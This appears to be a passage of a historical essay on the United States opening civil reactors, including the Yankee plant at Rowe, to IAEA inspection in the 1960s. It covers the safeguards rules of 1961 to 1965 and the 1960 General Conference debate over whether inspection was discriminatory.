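# United States Civil Reactors under Voluntary IAEA Inspection in the 1960s, and What a Similar Offer on AI Computing Would Involve

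## How civil reactors came under IAEA inspection

In the early 1960s the United States let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) check some of its own civil nuclear reactors. The Agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that what it oversees is not used for military purposes. The United States offered four small research and power reactors for inspection in September 1960, and in 1964 it added a large commercial power station, the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts.

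No treaty obliged the United States to open its civil reactors to inspection, and inspectors seemed to have little to find there. The country was already making nuclear weapons in quantity, in plants outside the offer, and inspecting a research reactor on Long Island revealed nothing about those plants. The offer makes sense only in light of the inspection system that Washington was then pressing other countries to accept. That system was meant to address the fact that reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

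### Why a power station matters to a weapons programme

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which splits readily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further nuclei and keep the chain reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and turns, in steps, into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. A reactor built to generate electricity makes plutonium this way even if its owner has no use for it.

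Extracting the plutonium requires a second plant. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004), workers dissolve the spent fuel rods in nitric acid and separate the plutonium from the rest, much of it highly radioactive. The work is hard and dangerous, but the plutonium can be separated chemically, whereas enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, requires separating atoms that are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent.

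Fresh power-reactor fuel cannot be made into a bomb at its usual enrichment of 2 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to *Background*, a chapter on reactor physics in a National Academies study of surplus weapons plutonium. Spent fuel, however, contains plutonium that can be used in a bomb. If the operator removes the fuel early, this is almost pure plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in longer, as suits a power company, heavier plutonium isotopes build up, but these can also be used in a bomb.

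Running at three-quarters of full output, the Rowe reactor would form about 100 kilograms of plutonium in its fuel each year. By the National Academies' rule of thumb, a reactor splits about one gram of heavy atoms for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Rowe produced about 600 megawatts of heat, so at three-quarters output it would split some 160 kilograms a year. A water-cooled reactor makes roughly 0.6 new fissile atoms for each one it destroys, which gives the figure of about 100 kilograms, though some of that plutonium splits before the fuel comes out. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave Congress a similar figure, more than 100 kilograms a year, in hearings printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965).

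An appendix to those hearings, written by the Commission's staff, describes two ways a government could cheat with a reactor. It could remove declared fuel, before or after use, or it could secretly put undeclared uranium in the reactor, let the neutrons turn part of it into plutonium, and take it out. Counting the declared fuel would reveal the first method but not the second. Small research reactors carry a different risk because many make little plutonium but run on highly enriched uranium, which is itself weapon material. They are easier to check, because an inspector can often see and count the fuel, and the reactor may not run if much of it is missing.

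Such checks are usually called safeguards. They detect diversion but do not physically prevent it. They deter a government only through its fear of what would follow if inspectors caught a diversion, which is why the Joint Committee appendix treats their effectiveness as ultimately a political question.

### The Statute and the three routes to inspection

The Statute of the IAEA, the Agency's founding treaty, came into force on 29 July 1957 (United Nations, 1957). It allows a reactor to come under inspection in three ways. A country that obtains fuel, equipment or a whole reactor through the Agency must accept inspection as a condition of the help. Two countries with their own supply agreement may ask the Agency to take over the checking. A country may also invite the Agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities.

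Almost all the inspection agreements followed the first two routes. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich 1966), by a former lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, counts the agreements in force or signed by mid-1965. It lists eight for projects that the IAEA had assisted and fifteen that made the IAEA responsible for checking American or British supplies. Only one country, the United States, had used the third route.

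Once a reactor is under safeguards, the Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the material, as needed to account for that material and check that the state is keeping its promise of peaceful use. The host government may send officials with them if this causes no delay. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not do so, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied material and equipment back.

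These penalties affect a state that receives its reactors or fuel from abroad on condition of inspection much more than a country that builds its own reactors, enriches its own uranium and has volunteered for inspection.

### American inspectors abroad

In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries civil nuclear technology. The United States began exporting reactors and fuel under two-country agreements in 1955, without waiting for the Agency. These agreements carried bilateral safeguards, under which the supplier did the checking itself. The first agreements needed little checking because they covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. From 1956, fuller agreements written with power stations in mind gave American inspectors rights of access in almost the same words as the Agency's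 Statute.

In the autumn of 1960, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated a progress report with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. According to the report, American safeguards were in place at 62 facilities in 23 countries. They covered more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water, a liquid that lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

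The Joint Committee hearings describe how the inspectors worked. They planned two visits a year, and the American embassy usually gave the host government about three weeks' notice. Before leaving, they compared the country's reports with the Commission's own shipping records and listed the discrepancies. At the reactor they counted the unused fuel elements, matched serial numbers where available, and ran a gamma-ray detector over a selection to confirm that the uranium was enriched. In the storage pool they counted the used elements and looked for the glow that intensely radioactive fuel gives off in water. They usually could not measure the fuel in a running core, so they read the power meter, the temperature and flow of the cooling water, and the control-rod settings, and judged whether these fitted the declared operation.

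Records alone would have been weak evidence because, as the Commission's staff pointed out, a government set on diverting material would also falsify them. The American system partly addressed this problem because the United States had shipped the fuel and often took it back for reprocessing, where a full analysis completed the accounting for the material.

The US government nevertheless regarded checking its own customers as a temporary arrangement. Seaborg told Congress that an international system would be more efficient and more objective than checks by the supplier, and from 1956 the bilateral agreements provided for talks on transferring the checks to the Agency. The first transfer came on 23 September 1963, when the United States, Japan and the Agency signed an agreement that made the Agency responsible for checking American supplies to Japan.

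### The rules of January 1961

The Agency needed working rules before it could take over anyone's inspections. The Statute gave it such broad powers that member states, especially those likely to be inspected, wanted to know how far it would use them. American officials concluded that a complete system for every kind of plant had no chance of approval, so they settled for building one in stages, beginning with small reactors. A divided General Conference backed the draft rules in September 1960, and the Board approved the final text on 31 January 1961.

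The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) set out four measures for reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, the nuclear material in them, and small research facilities. Each rule took legal effect only when a state signed an agreement containing it.

- **Design review.** The Agency examined the plans of a plant and approved them on two points only: that the plant would not further any military purpose, and that inspectors could do their work there.
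- **Records.** The state kept books on the plant's operation and on all safeguarded material, in a form agreed with the Agency, and held them for at least two years.
- **Reports.** The state sent in regular accounts, normally twice a year. It had 48 hours to report an accident or an abnormal loss of material, and it gave two weeks' notice of transfers that would change the quantity under safeguards.
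- **Inspections.** Inspectors examined the plant, audited the books, and counted, measured and sampled the material. They could make a special visit if a report raised questions or an emergency arose.

Several clauses addressed commercial concerns. Inspectors could test whether a plant's measuring instruments worked but could not examine their design, and Agency staff could not disclose industrial secrets.

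The most disputed point was how often inspectors could visit, because governments had come to treat the number of visits as the main measure of how burdensome the system was. An American proposal settled the matter. The rule started from the fact that nobody can measure the material in a reactor exactly. As more material passes through between visits, the possible error in the account grows until it could hide a theft. Inspectors were therefore to visit often enough to keep the error accumulated between visits within 0.2 kilograms of plutonium, uranium-233 or fully enriched uranium.

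Weaker uranium counted for less, by the square of its enrichment:

equivalent weight = weight of uranium × (fraction of uranium-235)²

A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent thus counted as 1.6 kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), and 125 kilograms of this fuel equalled the 0.2-kilogram limit.

A table applied this principle by setting the maximum number of routine inspections a year. A reactor that used or could produce up to 1 kilogram a year, in these equivalent units, had none. From 1 to 5 kilograms it had at most one, and each further 5 kilograms added another, up to six for 25 to 30 kilograms. Steps of 5 kilograms imply a measuring error of about 4 per cent, since 0.2 is 4 per cent of 5. According to the IAEA's (1960) summary of the draft for general readers, a 2-megawatt pool-type research reactor burning 90 per cent enriched uranium would have at most one routine inspection a year, and a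 100-megawatt power reactor with a graphite core and natural uranium fuel would have at most six.

These were upper limits, and the rules required the Agency to make as few visits as it needed. The 0.2-kilogram standard was also weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA defined "possible error" as one standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, about one measurement in three is off by more than that. Inspectors therefore could not reliably distinguish a 200-gram loss from measurement error, although the American account describes the visits as frequent enough to detect a diversion of that size.

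The larger gap was that the rules had no procedures for big power stations, where most of the world's civil plutonium would come from, or for reprocessing plants, where it would first be in a form that someone could carry away. Lay acknowledged this in his progress report, calling the system only a first step.

### Large reactors and the revision of 1965

The Board filled the first of these gaps on 26 February 1964. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) extended the existing table at the same rate to cover reactors of 100 megawatts and more. Where the extended table gave more than twelve visits a year, inspectors had access at all times. A plant like Rowe, at 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, would have qualified for continuous access, since the table gave it about twenty visits. The extension also closed a loophole in the 1961 rules, which had covered only the first generation of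 plutonium made from safeguarded material. For large reactors, safeguards now covered every later generation too.

The Board ordered a general review on the same day, according to the resolution in the IAEA's *Revision of the Agency's Safeguards System*. The revised system took effect on 28 September 1965, the date given in *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)*. Some of the changes reassured the countries under inspection. The Agency now reviewed a plant's design only to make sure that safeguards would work, so it no longer judged whether the plant might serve military ends. Inspectors could not operate a plant or give orders to its staff, and the Agency had to avoid hampering a country's economic or technical development.

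Other changes gave inspectors more power. Where they had access at all times, they could now arrive without notice, to the extent that effective safeguards required it. It was less clear whether they could also live at the site. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff told Congress that governments had accepted resident inspection in principle, but Willrich thought the text left the question open.

The revised rules also spelled out substitution, by which a state could release material from safeguards if it put an equal amount of the same element, of similar quality, in its place. The Agency tracked the quantity of material rather than the particular atoms. It added procedures for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for plants that convert uranium or make fuel in 1968. Both sets appear in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968).

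### Main events, 1960 to 1980

The dates from 1967 onwards come from *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation.

- **September 1960:** The United States offers four small reactors for inspection.
- **31 January 1961:** The Agency's Board approves the first safeguards rules.
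- **1 June 1962:** The first American inspection agreement enters into force.
- **23 September 1963:** Japan becomes the first country to move from American to Agency inspection.
- **26 February 1964:** The Board extends the rules to large reactors.
- **August 1964:** A new American agreement brings in the Yankee plant at Rowe.
- **28 September 1965:** The revised rules take effect.
- **2 December 1967:** President Johnson offers to open all American nuclear activities except those of direct national security significance.
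- **1 July 1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature. It enters into force on 5 March 1970.
- **18 November 1977:** The United States and the Agency sign the agreement that carries out Johnson's offer.
- **9 December 1980:** That agreement enters into force, five months after the Senate's consent.

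## What critics meant when they called safeguards discriminatory

Opponents of the Agency's inspection rules used "discriminatory" for five complaints that had little in common. Some objected to which countries would be inspected, some to inspection itself, and some to the exemption of weapons plants. An American offer to open reactors to inspection could address some of these complaints but was irrelevant to the others.

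The complaints peaked at the Agency's fourth General Conference, held in Vienna from 20 September to 1 October 1960. The Board of Governors had provisionally approved the rules in April, by 16 votes to none with the Soviet bloc, India and Ceylon abstaining, according to a telegram to the State Department (1960). The Board then decided to put the rules before the Conference, with only Canada voting against.

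### Bhabha's argument

The physicist Homi Bhabha, India's delegate, made the fullest case against the rules in a speech on 22 September, which appears in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1960). India had never opposed safeguards in principle, he said, but they had to apply equally to all countries. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The countries most advanced in atomic energy are the main producers of nuclear weapons, and nothing the Agency can impose will affect them.
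2. The burden will therefore fall on less industrialised countries, which are in no position to create a nuclear threat.
3. A burden on these countries alone widens the gap between them and the industrial ones, and so increases world tension.
4. Inspecting only programmes that are far from making weapons gives the world a false sense of security.
5. Safeguards therefore belong with nuclear disarmament, and powers that will not accept effective inspection cannot expect others to accept it.

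Bhabha compared the rules to caging a puppy in case it grew up to bite someone, while the tiger of nuclear armament roamed the world.

Bhabha's premise about the nuclear powers was sound, since the rules reached only what came through the Agency or what governments chose to submit. His premise that the other countries posed no threat was weaker, and he gave evidence against it himself. He told the same meeting that India had the knowledge to build reactors that would make plutonium for military use, though it had no intention of doing so. He mentioned this to show that India could advance without help and was not pleading its own case. But it also meant that at least one country criticizing the rules could make plutonium for military use, which inspectors were supposed to look for.

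Other speakers expected the number of such countries to grow. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1960) shows that France's delegate had warned the day before that progress with centrifuges might let more countries enrich uranium without the immense plants that only great powers could afford. In December Sterling Cole, the Agency's Director General, told the United Nations that weapon material seemed to be coming within reach of more and more governments.

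### The five complaints

Critics complained that only countries in need of outside supply would face inspection. This followed from the Statute, under which the Agency inspected only what it supplied or was asked to check. A country that made its own fuel and reactors needed nothing from the Agency and so did not have to admit its inspectors. The same rule for everyone therefore subjected only countries without a full nuclear industry to inspection. On the last day of the debate, Bhabha called the system "non-discriminatory in form but ... very discriminatory in practice" (IAEA, *Official Record of the Forty-Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1960).

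The Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, said much the same in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Thirty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1960). He said the rules would divide the world into inspecting countries, which had nuclear weapons, and inspected countries, most of them less developed. Tunisia's delegate said in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1960) that the rules ignored the source of the danger, because the donors of uranium, not the receivers, could put it to military use.

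The rules made inspection lighter for the smallest programmes, though they did not change which countries were liable to it. They exempted reactors below 3 megawatts, up to a total of 6 megawatts in any one country. Material supplied by the Agency came under safeguards only when a country's peaceful stock passed 2 tonnes of natural uranium, or 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. A country with up to five times those amounts had to submit one routine report a year and received no routine visits. Portugal's delegate expected most member states to face only simplified checks of this kind for the time being.

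The Soviet Union and its allies pressed the complaint about sovereignty hardest. Emelyanov argued that states gave up their sovereignty in exchange for fuel when they accepted the inspection rights that the United States held under its bilateral agreements. He said that handing inspections to the Agency would change little, because the Western powers expected to keep the same control under international cover. Byelorussia's delegate added that the Board, which would run the system, consisted mainly of "the providers and not the recipients".

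Emelyanov gave the example of neutral Austria, which had just started a research reactor fueled with highly enriched uranium. He said inspectors would have to come every two months, which would humiliate the country. He almost certainly overstated the frequency, since the rules would have allowed at most one routine visit a year to a 2-megawatt research reactor with similar fuel.

Brazil and the United Kingdom replied that member states had already accepted the principle of inspection when they ratified the Statute. According to a note from the British Embassy (1959) in Washington, Emelyanov had conceded in private that the Soviet Union accepted control over plutonium made from Agency-supplied material, and that its objection was to the particular system on offer.

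The Soviet Union was also competing for customers. Emelyanov told the Conference that his country had supplied 1,800 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel elements under 14 agreements, without inspection, while the United States had delivered 309 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures are not comparable, because the Soviet one appears to count whole fuel elements and the American one only the fissile part. Still, large-scale supply without inspection threatened the whole safeguards system. The Canadian delegate warned that Canada would have to reconsider its insistence on safeguards if other suppliers did not require them too.

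Critics also complained that inspection would slow the development of less advanced countries. Bhabha objected above all to safeguards on equipment. Many reactor parts also had ordinary industrial uses, so the controls would burden countries that could not make the parts themselves and hardly affect industrial countries. The controls would also work poorly, because a buyer with enough industry could copy the equipment. He also opposed inspection of uranium ore and concentrate. The world had a glut of both, and countries with their own deposits would rather develop them at higher cost than accept onerous conditions.

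Poland's delegate, Billig, said that safeguards had absorbed effort that should have gone into assistance and that the Agency risked exercising control without giving any help. Indonesia asked that the rules not hamper national programmes. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the Agency, traces some of this suspicion to negotiators' struggle to explain how the checks would work in practice. Developing states came to see the checks as an attempt by the great powers to limit access to nuclear technology.

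There was little evidence in 1960 that safeguards were holding anyone back, and the Agency had yet to carry out an inspection. Billig himself blamed the slowdown in nuclear power on technical difficulties and cheap coal and oil, and Poland had put off its own first power station. The British delegate, Michaels, said that research reactors would only have to keep records, which they needed anyway, and report from time to time. Poland and Czechoslovakia also said that reactors or fuel were now easy to obtain outside the Agency, and Czechoslovakia added that some suppliers asked for no safeguards at all. If so, the Agency's conditions could not have been much of an obstacle.

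The complaint about military plants was that the rules did not cover the plants the nuclear powers ran to make weapon material, so safeguards would not remove a single weapon. Critics argued that inspecting civil reactors would mean something only after states had banned nuclear weapons, stopped producing them and destroyed their stockpiles. The Ukrainian delegate, Zhmudsky, applied this argument to the offer of four American reactors, which John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had announced the day before. Zhmudsky noted that scores of other American reactors would remain outside inspection, including some that had nothing to do with peaceful uses. Byelorussia's delegate called the offer "mere window-dressing".

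Supporters were worried about a different danger, that civil supplies would help more countries build nuclear weapons, and safeguards could prevent that without touching existing arsenals. Michaels also called the rules a step towards controlled disarmament, whereas Emelyanov thought they would lull people into believing that disarmament had begun. None of the Soviet, Ukrainian or Byelorussian speakers offered to open a Soviet reactor to inspection.

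Critics in 1960 hardly mentioned commercial secrets or costs. The commercial argument against inspection is that inspectors see plant and records of commercial value, may pass on what they learn, and take up staff time, so inspected firms lose ground to competitors in countries without inspection. Emelyanov came closest to making it. Citing a French legal expert, he said that the Netherlands, Australia and Switzerland had to give up to the United States their rights in inventions made with American information, equipment or material. But that was a term of the supply agreements and would have applied even without inspections. Bulgaria's delegate said only that the system would involve considerable expenditure. Japan and West Germany, which took up the commercial complaint in 1967, voted for the rules in 1960.

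### Equal burden and equal obligation

The critics wanted equal burden, meaning that inspection would impose the same cost, intrusion and commercial risk on everyone. They also wanted equal obligation, meaning that everyone would be under the same prohibition and equally unable to opt out.

Countries can bear the same burden of inspection without having made the same commitments, and vice versa. A government might admit inspectors to every civil reactor it owned while still making bombs elsewhere and keeping the right to end the visits. A country whose only reactor was a 2-megawatt one from the Agency had promised peaceful use just as firmly as a country with a power station, but the exemption for small reactors could spare it routine inspections.

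| Complaint | What the United States could have done to answer it | Burden or obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Only countries that need outside supply face inspection | Submit civil reactors that it had built and fuelled itself, on the same terms as a buyer | Both |
| Inspection infringes sovereignty | Stop making inspection a condition of supply, as the Soviet Union did | Mostly obligation |
| Inspection slows less advanced countries | Agree to free equipment and ore from inspection, and pay for more assistance | Burden |
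| Military plants stay outside | Stop producing weapon material and open those plants to inspectors | Obligation |
| Inspectors expose secrets and raise costs | Open a commercial plant with secrets and competitors of its own | Burden |

Inspecting American reactors would have spread the burden beyond the buyers, but the obligations would still have differed. A buyer that sent the inspectors home risked losing its fuel, while the United States was offering inspection for an agreed period and could run its reactors without it.

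Once a great power had accepted inspectors at home, it would have been harder to call inspection humiliating, which was one part of the complaint about sovereignty. Emelyanov's main objection would have stood, because he objected to conditions that a supplier imposes on a customer, and a country that volunteers for inspection has no supplier.

The complaint about development fits the word "discriminatory" least well, because the same burden weighs more on a country with few trained engineers. Treating every country alike would not have closed the gap that worried Bhabha. India's own proposal therefore tied inspection to what each country was capable of doing.

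### The five-power draft and the vote

India drafted this alternative and submitted it with Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report of the United States Delegation to the Fourth Regular Session* (1961) summarises its principles:

- A country receiving nuclear material through the Agency would give a simple undertaking to use it, and any fissionable material made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
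- Above quantities set by the Board, it would also submit accounts of special fissionable material.
- For material of weapon strength, again above set quantities, it would negotiate a schedule of inspections with the Agency.
- The checks in each case would reflect the country's technological and industrial capacity, so far as this affected the chance of diversion.

The Board would have had to turn these principles into regulations for the next year's Conference. The draft met several of the critics' points, since most recipients would have faced little more than bookkeeping. But it left a serious gap, because natural uranium would apparently have needed only a promise, even though a reactor running on it makes plutonium. If a country's capacity was to decide how strict its checks were, India could have expected stricter checks than most, given Bhabha's own account of its abilities.

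The United States and fourteen other countries sponsored a rival draft, under which the Conference would take note of the Board's rules and invite the Board to consider the views expressed before putting the rules into effect. The Board would also review the rules after two years. Bhabha complained that taking note of the rules decided nothing. The Conference's Administrative and Legal Committee dealt with both drafts between 26 and 28 September. The committee votes below come from its report, *Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 1960).

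| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee: vote on the five-power draft first | 18 | 39 | 5 |
| Committee: add a paragraph on non-discrimination to the fifteen-power draft | 46 | 8 | 8 |
| Committee: recommend the amended fifteen-power draft | 44 | 14 | 5 |
| Committee: hold no vote on the five-power draft | 35 | 21 | 5 |
| Full Conference, 30 September: adopt the resolution | 43 | 19 | 2 |

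Austria, Sweden and Switzerland had proposed the paragraph on non-discrimination as an amendment. It stated that the procedures would guide the Board in negotiating agreements with member states, "having regard to the principle of non-discrimination between them in applying those procedures". This protected countries that came under the rules from harsher treatment than others in the same position. Bhabha had asked for an assurance that countries outside the rules would come under them too, and the paragraph did not give one. The American delegation called the amendment minor, and the other Western countries had agreed in advance to support it.

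The United States moved that the committee not vote on the five-power draft, arguing that the two drafts took mutually exclusive approaches and the committee had already chosen one. The drafts did conflict, since India's would have sent the Board back to write different rules. But as Emelyanov and the Czechoslovak delegate, Petrzelka, pointed out, the Conference was also asking the Board to weigh the opinions expressed, and a vote would have shown how many governments shared India's view. India's draft would probably have lost, but 21 delegations opposed the American motion, seven more than had just voted against the fifteen-power text.

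Supporters mostly replied to the charge of discrimination by denying that anyone would suffer. Canada's delegate, Wershof, was convinced that the rules would not harm any member in the slightest and would benefit the less developed countries in particular. He added that the Soviet arguments were really arguments for never having signed the Statute. Michaels pointed out that a government seeking help would negotiate its own agreement, so nobody would face control without consent. That answers a charge of coercion but not Bhabha's complaint, because the nuclear powers could run their own reactors without consenting to anything.

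Each side also claimed to speak for the poorer countries. Emelyanov said that the outvoted minority represented most of mankind. Later in the same meeting, Michaels noted that only five or six of the 14 votes against the text in committee came from less developed states, and that most such states had voted for it.

In the final vote, the number of opponents outside the Soviet bloc rose to eleven: Afghanistan, Burma, Ceylon, Cuba, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Iraq, Morocco, the United Arab Republic and Yugoslavia. Four of them had abstained in committee. Iraq's delegate said he had abstained there because he expected a vote on the five-power draft, and that he now felt obliged to vote against. Yugoslavia would have voted for the Indian text. The United States and its allies voted in favour, as did the European neutrals, every Latin American country that voted except Cuba, and several Asian states,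 including Pakistan. South Africa was the only African country in favour, while Ethiopia and Tunisia abstained.

The split also followed countries' existing supply agreements. Brazil, Denmark, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and South Vietnam were discussing the transfer of their American safeguards to the Agency, and all eight voted in favour. Emelyanov mocked such countries for exchanging one yoke for another they thought would be easier to bear. He was partly right, since American inspectors already had rights of access in these countries, and international inspectors might be more welcome. The United Arab Republic, Iraq and Indonesia had agreements with the Soviet Union that involved no inspection, so the Agency's rules would have been a new burden for them, and all three voted against.

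## The American offers of 1960 and 1964 and their purposes

John McCone announced the first American offer on 21 September 1960, the second day of the Vienna Conference and the day before Bhabha's speech. Adrian Fisher announced the second at a disarmament conference in Geneva on 5 March 1964. The two offers shared some purposes, but the second was also aimed at the Soviet Union.

### McCone's offer of September 1960

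The offer takes up one paragraph of the 23 in the IAEA's record of McCone's speech, which dealt mostly with subjects such as technical assistance, research and fellowships. The United States was prepared to submit two research reactors and two power reactors, all of a type and size that the proposed rules covered. If the Conference accepted the rules, the United States would ask the IAEA to inspect the four reactors for an agreed period.

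McCone urged other members to support the rules and to place more of their two-country arrangements under the Agency. The record does not show him asking any other government to open reactors it had built for itself.

In 1959 the United States had already invited Agency scientists to see some of its small power projects, and the visits began in 1960. McCone renewed that invitation in the same speech. Those scientists came as guests to study designs and operations, while inspectors would check the reactors under the Agency's rules.

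A 1968 paper by the Atomic Energy Commission dates the first offer to July 1961, which is at least nine months too late. The offer appears in the record of McCone's speech and in the progress report that Lay circulated to the National Security Council, which covers events only up to 15 October 1960. The Commission's paper may refer to a later formal request to the Agency. McCone had promised to make one once the rules were accepted, and the Board did not approve them until January 1961, so a request that July would fit. In 1964, Fisher told the Geneva conference that the invitation had gone out "some two years ago", which is closer to the date of the first inspection agreement than to the offer.

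### What the 1960 offer was for

The progress report, which the Commission and the State Department wrote for officials in Washington, gives two purposes for the offer. It was meant to provide a "field laboratory" for the Agency's procedures and to show that international inspection was "not an unwarranted infringement on national sovereignty".

The Agency needed somewhere to practise inspections. Earlier on the afternoon McCone spoke, the French delegate, Couture, had warned that unless the Agency applied its rules flexibly, it might have a safeguards system and no opportunity to use it. He said that uranium was so plentiful that mines were closing, and that few countries were likely to come to the Agency for fuel. No government had yet asked the Agency to supervise a two-country agreement. The American reactors would give inspectors work that did not depend on the uranium market or on another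 government's consent. The four were two research reactors, an experimental power reactor and a small power station, which made them a fair sample of what the first rules covered.

The United States aimed its demonstration about sovereignty at governments that might be inspected, although many of them, unlike the United States, depended on outside supply.

A third purpose was to win support for the rules. The progress report does not list it with the other two, but McCone's condition tied the offer to the outcome of the debate, and the report describes an organised campaign for the rules. The eight governments that told the Conference they favoured talks on moving their American safeguards to the Agency did so at Washington's request. The report also notes rumours that the Soviet Union would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit and without safeguards. If the rules failed, or if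 other suppliers did not apply comparable checks, the United States would have to reconsider its own safeguards policy.

Neither document mentions answering the charge of discrimination as a purpose of the offer. The record of McCone's speech is only a summary, so it may leave out something he said on the point. The omission is harder to explain in the progress report, which was written for officials who had no need of tact. The report treats India's opposition as an obstacle to outvote and predicts that it will continue. American officials must have known something of India's objections before the Conference, since India had abstained when the Board considered the rules in April. But the offer was a poor reply to the charge that inspection fell only on countries that needed outside supply. It covered four small reactors for a limited time and did not set out the principle that the United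 States should accept what it asked of others. On this evidence, answering the charge of discrimination was at most an unstated aim in 1960, and describing it as the offer's purpose is a later interpretation.

### Inspection in Johnson's programme of early 1964

That principle appeared in January 1964, two months into Lyndon Johnson's presidency, when his advisers were assembling proposals for the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The Committee had five members from NATO, although France stayed away, five from the Warsaw Pact, and eight non-aligned members, including India.

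McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, worked on the list with Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff and Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He sent the results to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. One item was "reciprocal inspection of large peaceful nuclear reactors both here and abroad". Another was an offer to let inspectors confirm that the United States was closing some of the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons.

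The second idea soon ran into difficulty. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* contains Seaborg's account of a White House meeting held a few days before the conference resumed. The government planned to close three plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and one at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Seaborg told Johnson that two of the Hanford reactors were old and could be inspected without trouble, but that the Savannah River reactor was essentially the same as four others that would keep operating, so inspectors who saw inside it would learn how those were built. McNamara and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, asked whether it would help if inspectors only stood in the doorway to see whether anyone was working, or monitored the electricity going in. Seaborg said he had no objection on those terms. He added that the United States might want to restart the reactors,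 and the participants agreed that the wording allowed for this.

Inspectors could count a civil power station's fuel and read its instruments without learning anything about the plants that made material for bombs. This made civil reactors one of the easiest things for the United States to offer.

Johnson's message reached the Committee on 21 January. Its point on the spread of nuclear weapons called for international safeguards on all transfers of nuclear material for peaceful use. It also called on the major nuclear powers to accept, in an increasing number of their own peaceful activities, the inspection they recommended for other states. Fisher later recalled this point as the fifth and last in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). Johnson's separate statement to the American public that morning, *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament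 Conference* (1964), described five proposals without mentioning civil reactors. He gave more attention to weapons plants and offered to close more of them if the Soviet Union did the same, "plant by plant, with inspection on both sides".

The table compares the civil reactor offer with the other proposals that involved inspection. The source for most of the outcomes is a history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began compiling in 1968.

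| Proposal | Inspection involved | Did it depend on Soviet agreement? | Outcome in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open civil reactors | IAEA safeguards on working plants | No | The United States opened Yankee; the Soviet Union opened nothing |
| Confirm closures of plutonium reactors already planned | A check that the reactors had stopped | No | Khrushchev's reply passed over the idea |
| Close further weapons plants in step | Inspection on both sides | Yes | Both governments announced cutbacks in April, without inspection |
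| End all production of weapon material | IAEA inspectors at declared plants, and each side's inspectors searching for hidden ones | Yes | The Soviet Union refused, fearing that it would reveal the size of its stockpile |
| Freeze the numbers and types of strategic missiles and bombers | On-site inspections, in a number left open | Yes | The Soviet Union called the inspection excessive |
| Set up observation posts against surprise attack | Observers on both sides' territory | Yes | The Soviet Union tied the posts to troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany |

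Only the first two proposals could go ahead without Moscow, and only the first involved regular access to a working plant.

### Fisher's announcement in Geneva

Fisher had just arrived to lead the American delegation when he spoke on 5 March. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Second Meeting* (1964) contains his full speech. He argued that every country had an interest in more nations using nuclear energy and no more nations making nuclear weapons. Because energy and weapons relied on the same materials and technology, the use of nuclear energy could spread safely only with effective checks. The United States had distributed nuclear material worth about $82.5 million, and its reactors and smaller test assemblies were in 24 countries, all under safeguards.

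He then expanded on both parts of Johnson's point. Suppliers would agree to transfer nuclear material and essential equipment, and recipients to accept them, only under IAEA safeguards or similar arrangements. The nuclear powers would open more of their own civil plants to inspection. The United States had begun with its smaller reactors, and inspectors were by then visiting two at Brookhaven, New York, and a power reactor in Ohio. It would next invite the IAEA to inspect the Yankee plant.

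Fisher gave two reasons for offering Yankee. Inspecting it would help the Agency develop its techniques for large reactors and show that those techniques worked, and it would set an example for the other nuclear powers. He hoped they would open large civil reactors of their own, and he urged the Soviet Union in particular to do so. If the Soviet Union agreed, the two governments could discuss placing more plants under inspection. Fisher said the United States would go ahead with Yankee "whether or not other States reciprocate", because he considered progress on safeguards an important objective in itself.

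Bundy's memorandum had proposed reciprocal inspection, but the United States made the offer unconditional. That gave up whatever bargaining value Yankee had, but a Soviet refusal could no longer keep the Agency from inspecting its first large American reactor.

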